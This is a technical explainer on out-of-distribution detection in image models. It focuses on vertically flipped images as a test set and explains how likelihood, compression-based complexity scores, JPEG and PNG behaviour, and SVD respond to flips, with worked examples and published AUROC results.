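# Vertically flipped images as a test of out-of-distribution detection

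## Out-of-distribution detection and the flipped-image test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. Data from the same source as the training set are called in-distribution (ID), and a detector should flag data from any other source. The task matters because most models return an answer for any input, often a confident one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) mention in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that merely rotating a handwritten digit can make a neural network predict a different digit with high confidence. In the flipped-image test, researchers flip ordinary test images top to bottom and measure how well a detector separates the flipped copies from the originals.

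Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition are closely related to out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that researchers have studied them separately. The settings differ mainly in where the unfamiliar inputs come from. In open-set recognition they are usually held-out classes of the same dataset, while in OOD detection they usually come from another dataset, though flipped images do not.

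### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A detector gives each input $x$ an OOD score $o(x)$ and flags the input when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Higher scores mean more abnormal inputs here, though some papers reverse the sign. *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common way to set the threshold, which is to choose $\tau$ so that a high fraction of ID data, say 95%, is not flagged. This requires no OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can collect a sample of everything a system might meet.

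Raising the threshold for flagging an input as OOD reduces false alarms but misses more OOD inputs, so papers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more abnormal than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. Suppose five ID images score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and five OOD images score 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The OOD image with score 3 scores higher than two ID images, the one with score 6 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 2 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21 of the 25 possible pairs, an AUROC of 84%. A threshold of 5.5 on the same scores flags four of the five OOD images and raises one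 false alarm.

An AUROC of 50% is chance level, and 100% is perfect separation. A figure well below 50% means that the detector ranks the two groups backwards. The AUROC can also be 50% when the two sets of scores do not overlap, if half of the OOD images score below every ID image and half score above every ID image.

### Where the scores come from

Many detectors start from a generative model, which learns to represent the distribution of its training data and can often give an input a likelihood. The obvious OOD score is then the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p(x)$. Two quantities from information theory help in reading such scores. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is its average information content,

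$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

which is large when $p$ spreads its probability over many outcomes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $p$ lies from a second distribution $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For continuous data an integral replaces each sum. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a model $q$ wrongly gives heads a probability of 90%, the divergence of the fair coin from that model is about 0.74 bits, and the average log-likelihood of real tosses under the model is −1.74 bits. The sum works out this way for any pair of distributions:

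$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log q(x)] = -H(p) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

In training, $p$ is the distribution of the training data and its entropy $H(p)$ is fixed, so raising the average log-likelihood is equivalent to reducing the divergence. $H(p)$ describes the whole dataset and is different from the entropy of the pixel values within one image.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it, usually row by row from the top left corner. The product of the predicted probabilities, $p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, is the image's exact likelihood under the model.

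A normalizing flow also gives an exact likelihood, by another route. It passes the image through an invertible function $f$ whose output should follow a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard Gaussian, and computes

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Glow, the flow that most OOD studies use, builds $f$ largely from coupling layers. Each coupling layer splits its input into two halves, feeds one half to a neural network, and uses the network's outputs to scale and shift the other half.

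A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which maps an image to a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over a short code $z$, and a decoder, which maps codes back to images. It does not give an exact likelihood. Training maximises a lower bound on it,

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}[\log p(x\mid z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)),$$

where the first term rewards faithful reconstruction and the second penalises codes that stray from a fixed prior distribution $p(z)$.

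A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds Gaussian noise to an image in many small steps until nothing of the image remains. The usual likelihood is again a lower bound, with one KL term for each noise level. Detectors often skip the likelihood and instead add some noise to the input, use the model to remove it, and compare the result with the input. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) point out in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* that the amount of noise acts as an adjustable bottleneck, since more noise leaves less of the input for the model to copy.

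A plain autoencoder also compresses an image to a code and rebuilds it, but it has no probability model, so it gives no likelihood. Its OOD score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x - r(x)\rVert$, where $r(x)$ is the rebuilt image. This score assumes that the model accurately rebuilds only images like those it was trained on. Graham and colleagues explain that the model rebuilds even ID images poorly when the code is too small and can copy any image when the code is too large.

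A classifier models $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of each label $y$ given the image $x$, and does not give the likelihood of the image. Detectors compute their scores from the classifier's outputs, such as how low its highest class probability is, or from its internal features, such as their distance to the nearest cluster of training features. Training rewards only correct labels, so the classifier can discard any information in the image that the labels do not depend on.

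### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN surprise

A generative model can give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images like its training data, the opposite of what one would expect from a good model. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits an ideal compressor based on the model would use for each colour value, so lower means more likely. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and SVHN images 2.389, a difference of about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 colour values in an image. VAEs and PixelCNN showed the same reversal, while a Glow model trained on SVHN ranked the two datasets correctly. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020)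 measured an AUROC of 6.4% when using the CIFAR-10 model's likelihood to detect SVHN images, far below the 50% expected from chance. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) traces the effect to the entropy term in the equation above, which favours simpler datasets. Researchers are still proposing remedies, including the one in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026).

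### Making a flipped test set

The reversal shows how much a detector's result can depend on the choice of datasets. CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ in subject, colour, contrast, texture and how they were collected, and a detector may respond to any of these differences, so its success is no more informative than its failure. *CSI* (2020), which introduced a detector based on contrastive learning, warns that a detector can pick out some standard OOD datasets from simple data statistics, without recognising what the pictures show. One remedy is to use datasets from more similar sources. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, after removing the overlapping classes, because both collections come from the same pool of tiny web images.

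Flipping matches the ID and OOD sets as closely as possible. In an image with rows numbered from 1 to $H$, a vertical flip (VFlip) moves the pixel at row $i$, column $j$ to row $H+1-i$, column $j$. The experimenter trains the detector as usual, keeps the original test images as the ID sample, labels their flipped copies as OOD, and computes the AUROC between the two sets. Both sets contain the same subjects from the same cameras, with the same colours and contrast. Morningstar and colleagues tested vertical and horizontal flips (HFlip) of five datasets alongside the conventional pairs. Eight of the fifteen test pairs in the comparison by Graham and colleagues use flips.

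The match is not quite perfect for real photographs. Digital cameras reconstruct colour from a mosaic of sensor cells, and JPEG compression works on a grid of blocks. Both can leave directional traces. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to tell mirrored photographs from unmirrored ones and found that it relied partly on such traces, often near the corners of the image. The experiments used left–right mirroring, but the argument about processing also applies to other symmetries. A detector might therefore, in principle, catch flipped photographs by detecting these processing traces instead of the content of the scene.

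The AUROC compares random flipped images with random originals, not each flipped image with its own original. Suppose five originals score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and flipping adds 1 to every score. Each flipped image now scores higher than its own original, but across all 25 possible pairs the flipped image scores higher in only 15, which gives an AUROC of 60%. With 10,000 images spaced the same way, the AUROC would be 50.005%. The AUROC can therefore be near chance even when flipping consistently raises the scores, if the increase is small compared with the ordinary variation between images.

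A vertical flip also differs from turning a picture upside down, which rotates it by 180 degrees. The rotation reverses both the rows and the columns, so it equals a vertical flip followed by a horizontal one. A camera mounted upside down produces a rotated image. A vertical flip produces a mirror image, like a reflection in a still lake, so any lettering stays mirrored however the print is turned. The two results look almost alike for a subject with left–right symmetry, such as a face seen from the front.

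### Is a flip a semantic change?

Researchers usually divide distribution shifts into semantic shift, where the images show something new, such as an unknown class of object, and covariate shift, where the images look different but the correct labels stay the same. Vertical flips don't fit clearly into either category.

An upside-down face is still a face, and labels such as "smiling" still apply. By the definition, this is covariate shift, though a drastic one, since a collection of upright portraits contains nothing like it. An upside-down shirt is a milder case, because people do see shirts that way round on a bed or a table. Mirroring a shirt from left to right changes only details. Lin and colleagues found that the collar and the side the buttons are on can reveal that an image has been mirrored.

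Mirroring an image of a car may produce no distribution shift. Cars face left about as often as right, and *Reflection Invariance* (2015) reports that people recognise mirrored objects and scenes as well as the originals. Lin and colleagues write this condition as $D(x)=D(T(x))$, where $D$ is the distribution and $T$ is the reflection. Where it holds exactly, reflected images are in-distribution data and no detector can beat chance. For cars, only details such as the number plate break the symmetry. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) similarly says that mirrored versions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ from the originals "only by one latent dimension", and finds the near-chance scores of most earlier methods unsurprising. Some subjects also have no clear up or down; CSI gives steel surfaces, textiles and aerial photographs as examples of images that look the same under rotation.

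A 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9, but a 6 flipped vertically becomes a backwards 9, which is not a digit. A flipped 0, 3 or 8 hardly changes, and a flipped 2 can pass for a 5. A single AUROC for a flipped set of handwritten digits therefore combines results for images that have hardly changed, images that now look like another known class, and shapes that belong to no class.

Papers disagree on how to interpret flipped images. Li and colleagues built a detector with one part aimed mainly at semantic information and another at statistical information such as image complexity, and they used vertically flipped images as a special test of the semantic part. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) presents DISC, a detector that tries to identify the kind of shift as well as its presence. The paper classes horizontal flips of CIFAR-10 as "near-distribution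 shifts", along with small adversarial perturbations and a black patch over part of the image, and it separates these from "semantic OODs", which are butterflies and handwritten digits. In its histograms for nine existing detectors, the scores of the flipped images stay close to the ID peak.

Part of the disagreement is over what "semantic" means. Li and colleagues contrast it with "statistical", so a change that rearranges an image's content without altering its complexity can count as semantic. Jaziri and colleagues contrast it with "covariate" and reserve it for new classes. The two groups also flip images in different directions, and a mirrored horse is a much smaller departure than an upside-down one. The usual definitions support Jaziri and colleagues, at least for photographs, because a flip hardly ever changes what the picture shows. It does change the layout, and testing for that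 is useful whether or not the change is called semantic.

The classification affects what counts as a good result. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) separated the two kinds of shift using photographs and sketches, and found new classes harder to detect than a new style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) also found that modern detectors flag altered renderings of known classes better than new classes, even at a similar visual distance from the training images, and treats that sensitivity as a confounder. By that standard, a detector raises a false alarm if it flags an upside-down dog that the classifier still labels correctly. But if the detector is meant to check whether a scanner has loaded its images the right way up, the same flag is correct.

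## What a flip leaves unchanged in an image

A vertical flip leaves most of the usual image statistics unchanged, whether or not it counts as a semantic change. For example, a column of four grey pixels might have the values (200, 180, 60, 40) from top to bottom, light above and dark below, as in a photograph of a field under a bright sky. The flipped column is (40, 60, 180, 200). For comparison, swapping only the two middle pixels of the original gives the shuffled column (200, 60, 180, 40).

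All three columns contain the same four values, so they have the same histogram, the same mean of 120 and the same variance. Each value makes up a quarter of the pixels, so the entropy of the pixel values is 2 bits in every column. A detector that used only the histogram could not distinguish the three columns.

Differences between neighbouring pixels distinguish the shuffle from the original and the flip. Ignoring signs, the differences are 20, 120 and 20 in both the original and the flip, which sum to 160. In the shuffle they are 140, 120 and 140, which sum to 400. Image compressors save space by exploiting small differences, for example by storing "20 less than the pixel above" instead of 180. Written in binary, the three differences take 17 digits for the original, 17 for the flip and 23 for the shuffle, not counting signs or the other data a real file format needs. A compressor therefore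 needs more bits for the shuffle than for the original, but few or no extra bits for the flip.

A flip does change simple statistics that depend on direction. The signed differences sum to −160 in the original and +160 in the flip. (The shuffle also gives −160, because the signed sum depends only on the first and last pixels.) A detector that learned only that photographs tend to be brighter at the top could flag many flipped photographs without recognising anything in them. So a good result on flipped images rules out the histogram and the compressed size as explanations, but does not prove that the detector recognises objects.

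### The input-complexity score

Compressed size became important in OOD detection as a way to correct the likelihood reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, argued that generative models give simple images high likelihoods whatever they show, and proposed to subtract the simplicity out. Their score for an image $x$ under a trained model $M$ is

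$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x\mid M) - L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the image after lossless compression. Both terms are in bits per dimension, and a higher score means a more abnormal image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a familiar photograph whose compressed file takes 4.5, and 2.4 for a house number whose file takes 2.9. The house number has the higher likelihood. But the scores are −1.0 for the photograph and −0.5 for the house number, so the house number now counts as the more abnormal of the two.

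The score also has a reading as a likelihood ratio. A lossless compressor implicitly assigns a probability to every image, since a file of $n$ bits corresponds to a probability of $2^{-n}$. If $M_0$ stands for the compressor treated as a model, then, apart from the division by the number of dimensions,

$$S(x) = \log_2 \frac{p(x\mid M_0)}{p(x\mid M)}.$$

The compressor works tolerably well on any image, while the trained model is specialized for its training data. A positive score means the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the model does. Serrà and colleagues mention zero as a possible threshold, though they report only AUROCs in their experiments.

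Writing $Fx$ for the flipped image, the effect of a flip on the score is

$$S(Fx) - S(x) = \log_2\frac{p(x\mid M)}{p(Fx\mid M)} - \big[L(Fx)-L(x)\big].$$

If both images compress to nearly the same size, the bracket is close to zero, and the score changes by about as much as the model's log-likelihood does. The correction therefore neither adds to the model's sensitivity to flips nor reduces it.

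The evidence that complexity drives likelihood is strong. Serrà and colleagues trained Glow and PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and scored images from 12 datasets, all resized to 32×32 pixels. For the PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, average log-likelihoods ranged from −0.25 bits per dimension for images of one constant colour to −8.22 for random noise, with SVHN at −1.19 and CIFAR-10's test images at −2.21. In a more controlled experiment, they smoothed random noise by averaging it over larger and larger squares, and the likelihood rose steadily as the images became simpler. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and about −0.77 for models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

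The table gives their AUROCs, in per cent, for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF, a lossless image format newer than PNG, as the compressor. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, $S$ | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 1.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 100.0 |
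| SVHN | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| TinyImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The correction reverses the worst failures but helps much less with CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as those of CIFAR-10. Flipped images are an extreme case of the same difficulty. The ID scores in this experiment come from the training images, so CIFAR-10's own test images should give about 50%, but the last row shows 61.8% for the corrected score with Glow. Part of the 73.6% for CIFAR-100 therefore probably reflects the difference between training images and images the model has not seen.

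The result also depends on the compressor. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for detecting MNIST's handwritten digits was 84.1% with PNG, 49.3% with JPEG2000 and 99.7% with FLIF. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, JPEG2000 did better than PNG, with 97.4% compared to 78.7%. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) objects that the choice of complexity estimate can be arbitrary, and that some kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

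### Later versions of the correction

Retests have given mixed results. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, used JPEG2000 and measured 94.1% for SVHN with a model trained on CIFAR-10, close to the original result. They got 36.0% for TinyImageNet, whereas Serrà and colleagues report 87.5% for Glow with the same compressor. Training on SVHN and testing on CIFAR-10 gave 8.1%, a severe failure on a pair that plain likelihood handles almost perfectly. Yet Li and colleagues, who used a VAE and PNG, measured 99.3% for the corrected score on that pair. The models and compressors differ, but that may not explain the 91-point gap.

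Osada and colleagues conclude that adding the two quantities is too crude. They fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to pairs of values from the training images, each consisting of an image's complexity and the log-density of its code in the flow's latent space. An image is suspicious if its pair of values is unusual, even when neither value is unusual alone. With a flow called ResFlow trained on CIFAR-10, this gave 93.5% for SVHN, 99.9% for CelebA and 93.5% for TinyImageNet. A flip should barely change an image's complexity, so any detection would have to come from the latent density. Osada and colleagues say they did not explore detecting new kinds of object.

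Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022), in *Shaken, and Stirred*, looked for images whose compressed size is a poor guide to their likelihood. Images of a single colour all compress to almost the same size, but their log-likelihoods under a CIFAR-10 PixelCNN++ ranged from about −20,000 to 0 depending on the colour. Images made of repeating colour sequences had compressed sizes from about 250 to 25,000 but hardly differed in likelihood.

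Their alternative replaces the compressor with rearranged copies of the image itself. "Stirring" makes seven copies: three rotations, a left–right mirror image, and three rotations of the mirror image. One of the seven is the vertical flip. The score adds up how far the log-likelihood of the original exceeds that of each copy, and it should be large for ID images, whose layout the model has learned. With the original included there are eight versions, and the sum simplifies to

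$$\sum_{g}\big[\log p(x)-\log p(gx)\big] = 8\Big[\log p(x) - \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_{\text{all }8}\log p(gx)\Big],$$

where $g$ on the left runs over the seven changes. This rewriting is not in the paper, but it makes the connection with input complexity plain. The average over the eight versions does the job of the compressed size. Flipping the image only reorders the eight versions, so the average stays exactly the same, which is more than most file formats can guarantee. (The full method also filters out images with extreme likelihoods first.) Umapathi and colleagues report about 95% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Across their natural-image datasets stirring did about 14% better on average than the complexity score with PNG, and about 5% better than the score with whichever compressor gave the smallest file.

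*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) takes the complexity estimate from the diffusion model's own loss. That loss is the error in predicting the noise added to an image, and when little noise is added, the prediction is easier for simple images, familiar or not. The complexity-corrected likelihood ratio (CCLR) is therefore the average loss over the lower noise levels minus the average over all levels. For a model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC rose from 78.4% with the full loss to 98.5% when the correction used the lower half of the noise levels, and to 100% when it used the lower third or less.

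On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the same correction raised the AUROC only from 94.1% to at most 96.4%. The 94.1% is surprising because Li and colleagues measured 19.3% for a diffusion model's likelihood on this pair. Goodier and Campbell use absolute instead of squared errors and give more weight to the noisier levels, so their "full loss" already differs noticeably from a standard likelihood. Flipping an image would probably change the low-noise loss little, because removing a little noise depends mostly on local detail. But unlike a file size, this loss comes from a trained network, and nothing guarantees that the network will produce the same loss for both orientations.

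*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) agrees that robust likelihood-based detection has to correct for low-level complexity. Its method trains the diffusion model on an encoder's features instead of pixels.

### JPEG, PNG and other image formats

How close $L(Fx)$ comes to $L(x)$ depends on the format. What follows is derived from how the formats work, not from measurements. Serrà and colleagues did not test flips, and few, if any, AUROCs have been published for compression-based scores on flipped images.

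JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of cosine waves, using the discrete cosine transform (DCT). A one-dimensional version with four pixels works the same way. Its coefficients are

$$X_k = c_k\sum_{n=0}^{3} x_n\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi(2n+1)k}{8}\Big),\qquad k=0,1,2,3,$$

with $c_0=\tfrac12$ and $c_k=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}$ otherwise. The first coefficient is proportional to the average brightness, and later ones describe finer and finer variation. For the three pixel columns the coefficients are:

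| Column | $X_0$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (200, 180, 60, 40) | 240 | 137.0 | 0 | −35.1 |
| Flip (40, 60, 180, 200) | 240 | −137.0 | 0 | 35.1 |
| Shuffle (200, 60, 180, 40) | 240 | 72.1 | 0 | 121.7 |

Reversing the pixels leaves each cosine wave unchanged if $k$ is even and negates it if $k$ is odd. The flip therefore changes only the signs of the odd coefficients. The shuffle moves much of the variation from the coarsest wave to the finest, which JPEG stores least efficiently.

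JPEG encodes an image in blocks of eight by eight pixels. In a full image whose height is a multiple of eight pixels, a vertical flip turns each block upside down and reverses the order of the rows of blocks. Within each block, the flip changes the sign of the coefficients with odd vertical frequency. JPEG rounds positive and negative coefficients alike and uses the same number of bits for both, so these sign changes do not affect the length of the encoded coefficients.

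The block averages are the exception, because JPEG stores each one as a difference from the average of the previous block, going through the image row by row. A greyscale image of 32×32 pixels has four rows of four blocks. The flip keeps the order of blocks within each row, so 12 of the 16 differences stay the same. The other four are the first block's value and the three jumps from the end of one row to the start of the next, and a flip can slightly increase or decrease the number of bits needed to store them.

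The argument holds only if the flipped blocks line up with the original ones. They do for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, whose images are 32 pixels high. MNIST and FashionMNIST images are 28 pixels high, so the encoder pads them at the bottom, and a flip shifts the block boundaries by four rows. The coefficients then do change, and the file size may change a little more, though there is no obvious reason for it to consistently grow or shrink.

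The same calculation applies to a detector that does not compress anything. *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models* (O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov, 2024) describes one that counts how often each digit comes first in the DCT coefficients of 8×8 blocks. In natural images these counts roughly follow Benford's law, under which 1 is the most common leading digit and 9 the rarest, and the score is the distance from that law. Most of the corruptions they tried, such as blur and fog, increased the median distance. A leading digit does not depend on the coefficient's sign, so with aligned blocks a flip leaves the score exactly the same. In the example, the nonzero coefficients of the original and the flip begin with 2, 1 and 3, and those of the shuffle with 2, 7 and 1. O'Mahony and colleagues did not test flips, but identical scores give an AUROC of exactly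 50%.

PNG predicts each pixel from neighbours it has already stored, to the left and above, then compresses the prediction errors by looking for repeated sequences and giving frequent values short codes. If it uses only the pixel above, a vertical flip reverses the sign of most errors. A code based on how often each value occurs takes the same number of bits after this reversal. But a flip can still change the file size slightly. Some of PNG's prediction rules combine the left, upper and upper-left neighbours, and after a flip these rules use different pixels. The first row, which has nothing above it, is now the old bottom row. The search for repeats also processes the rows in the opposite order.

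JPEG2000 and FLIF behave much like PNG in this respect. JPEG2000 treats odd and even rows differently, and flipping an image of even height swaps them. None of these formats was trained on upright photographs, so there is no built-in reason for the upright version to compress to a smaller file. A small systematic difference is still possible, for instance if a format's scanning order suits images with sky at the top and textured ground at the bottom.

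### SVD and the DEC score

The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives an exact result with no conditions on the image height. It writes an image channel, treated as a matrix $X$, as

$$X = U\Sigma V^{\top},$$

where $U$ and $V$ have perpendicular columns of length one and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values in decreasing order. Keeping only the $k$ largest values gives $X_k$, the best approximation of that rank. A simple image needs few values for a good approximation and a complex one needs many.

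A vertical flip multiplies $X$ by a matrix $P$ that reverses the order of the rows. Since $P^{\top}P = I$, the decomposition of the flipped image is

$$PX = (PU)\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}.$$

The singular values are the same. The approximation of the flipped image is the flipped approximation, $PX_k$, and its errors are the old errors in a different order:

$$\lVert PX-PX_k\rVert = \lVert X-X_k\rVert .$$

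This holds for both squared and absolute errors. It also holds for any other reordering of the rows, which is unusual for a compressor. Putting all the rows of a photograph in random order would not change its SVD complexity. The three pixel columns, treated as single-column matrices, each have one singular value of about 278.6, so a measure based on SVD would not distinguish the shuffled or flipped column from the original.

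Li and colleagues use SVD in the statistical part of their detector, which they call dataset entropy-mutual calibration (DEC). It is a variant of the input-complexity score, and it works as follows. The method first fixes a number of singular values, $n_{\mathrm{id}}$, and measures the average reconstruction error of ID images at that number. For a test image it finds the smallest number $n$ that brings the error down to the same level. The complexity term is then

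$$C(x)=\begin{cases} n/n_{\mathrm{id}} & \text{if } n<n_{\mathrm{id}},\\ 2-n/n_{\mathrm{id}} & \text{if } n\ge n_{\mathrm{id}}.\end{cases}$$

With $n_{\mathrm{id}}=20$, an image that needs 20 values gets 1, and images that need 15 or 25 both get 0.75. The original complexity score gives credit to ever more complex images, and the second line of the formula removes that credit. The final score, in which higher means more normal, is

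$$\mathrm{DEC}(x)=\log p(x)+C(x)\cdot s,$$

where $s$ is a constant that brings the two terms to a similar scale.

DEC works well when the out-of-distribution images differ in complexity from the training images. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC for SVHN from 24.9% to 87.8%. Adding noise keeps the subject of the picture, as flipping does, but makes the image harder to compress. For CIFAR-10 images with a small amount of added noise, plain likelihood reached an AUROC of 94.3% and DEC reached 98.1%.

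For a flipped image, $n$ is the same as for the original, so $C(Fx)=C(x)$ and

$$\mathrm{DEC}(x)-\mathrm{DEC}(Fx)=\log p(x)-\log p(Fx).$$

The complexity term cancels when an image is compared with its own flip. Li and colleagues argue more generally that flipping leaves the entropy of the dataset unchanged, so a method that relies on compressors becomes ineffective. They also tried JPEG and PNG in place of SVD, but with these an image and its flip have only approximately equal complexity, for the reasons above. The choice of compressor had large effects in other tests. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, DEC scored 34.1% with SVD, 31.1% with JPEG and 99.9% with PNG. Li and colleagues attribute the difference between JPEG and PNG to average file sizes, since FashionMNIST images took 1.12 times as many bits as MNIST images in JPEG and 1.92 times as many in PNG.

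However, they do not report a DEC result for flipped images. Their table for flips has one row for plain likelihood and one labelled "Resultant(=PHP)", which equates the whole detector with its other part, the post-hoc prior (a prior fitted to the codes of the training images). This label is a simplification, because the complexity term is equal for an image and its flip but varies between images, so adding it could change the spread of scores and shift the AUROC somewhat. DEC is "ineffective" in the sense that it has no information about orientation, but its AUROC on flipped images need not equal that of plain likelihood.

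### Flips compared with other rearrangements

Researchers could build a matched OOD set by rearranging the pixels in many other ways, but most preserve less than a flip does. The table compares them for a square photograph. The "radially averaged spectrum" comes from splitting the whole image into waves and averaging the power of all waves with the same wavelength, whatever their direction. The entries come from the definitions, not from published measurements. "Usually" and "nearly" refer to ordinary photographs.

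| Transformation | Histogram | Total neighbour difference | Radially averaged spectrum | JPEG or PNG size | SVD complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical or horizontal flip | same | same | same | nearly the same | same |
| 180° rotation | same | same | same | nearly the same | same |
| 90° rotation | same | same | same | usually close | same |
| Wrap-around shift | same | differs at the seam | same | usually close | same |
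| Patch shuffle | same | differs at patch edges | changed | usually larger | usually changed |
| Full pixel shuffle | same | usually much larger | nearly flat | usually much larger | usually larger |

A 90-degree rotation exchanges horizontal and vertical differences, so their total stays the same but the separate sums do not. This matters for PNG, which stores pixels row by row, and to a lesser extent for JPEG, whose standard rounding table is not quite symmetric between the two directions. Photographs also tend to have different amounts of horizontal and vertical structure, which a detector could use to recognize a 90-degree rotation but not a flip.

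A wrap-around shift moves every row down and puts the rows that fall off the bottom back at the top. It leaves the power spectrum exactly the same, because it changes only the positions of the waves, but it creates a seam where the old top and bottom edges meet. Shifting the example column by one pixel gives (40, 200, 180, 60), which raises the sum of absolute differences from 160 to 300. The seam has a large effect there because the column has only three pairs of neighbours. In an image of 32 rows, it affects one of 31 boundaries between rows, but it may be a sharp edge across the full width.

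Patch shuffles have more seams. The "shaking" method of Umapathi and colleagues cuts the image into halves or quarters and rearranges them so that no piece stays in place. Swapping the top and bottom halves is the same as a wrap-around shift by half the height. They chose large pieces because these preserve most local detail, and smaller pieces would preserve less. A detector might flag a patch shuffle because of the seams alone, so a good result on one is weaker evidence that the detector responds to layout than a good result on a flip.

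A full pixel shuffle keeps only the histogram. It turns a photograph into something close to noise, which would usually make a much larger PNG file, so a detector can use file size to identify the shuffled image without any knowledge of the training data.

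## What theory predicts for likelihood on flipped images

Compressors treat a photograph and its vertical flip almost alike, so a likelihood-based detector can notice a flip only if its trained model gives upright images a higher likelihood. The identity that links average log-likelihood to entropy and KL divergence shows when a model should do so. Write $p$ for the distribution of the ID data, $q$ for that of the OOD data and $m$ for the trained model. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* applies the identity to both datasets, and subtracting the OOD result from the ID result gives the mean gap in log-likelihood:

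$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log m]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log m] = \big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)\big]+\big[H(q)-H(p)\big].$$

A detector needs this gap to be positive. Training makes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)$ small, so the first bracket normally increases the gap. The second bracket does not involve the model, and it is negative whenever the OOD data are simpler than the ID data.

The CIFAR-10 Glow model averages 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.389 on SVHN. Each average is the sum of a divergence and an entropy. Nobody has measured the two terms separately, because entropy is very hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. If the entropies were 3.3 for CIFAR-10 and 1.9 for SVHN, the divergences would be about 0.16 and 0.49. The model would then fit CIFAR-10 better, with about a third of the divergence, but still assign SVHN the higher average likelihood.

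A higher mean log-likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10 does not guarantee that most individual pairs of images come out in the wrong order. *Entropic Issues* uses Chebyshev's inequality to get from the means to individual pairs. If SVHN's mean is higher by $\mu$, and the variances of the two datasets' log-likelihoods add up to $\sigma^2$, a random SVHN image has a higher log-likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image with probability at least $1-\sigma^2/\mu^2$. With $\mu=4\sigma$, this lower bound is about 94%.

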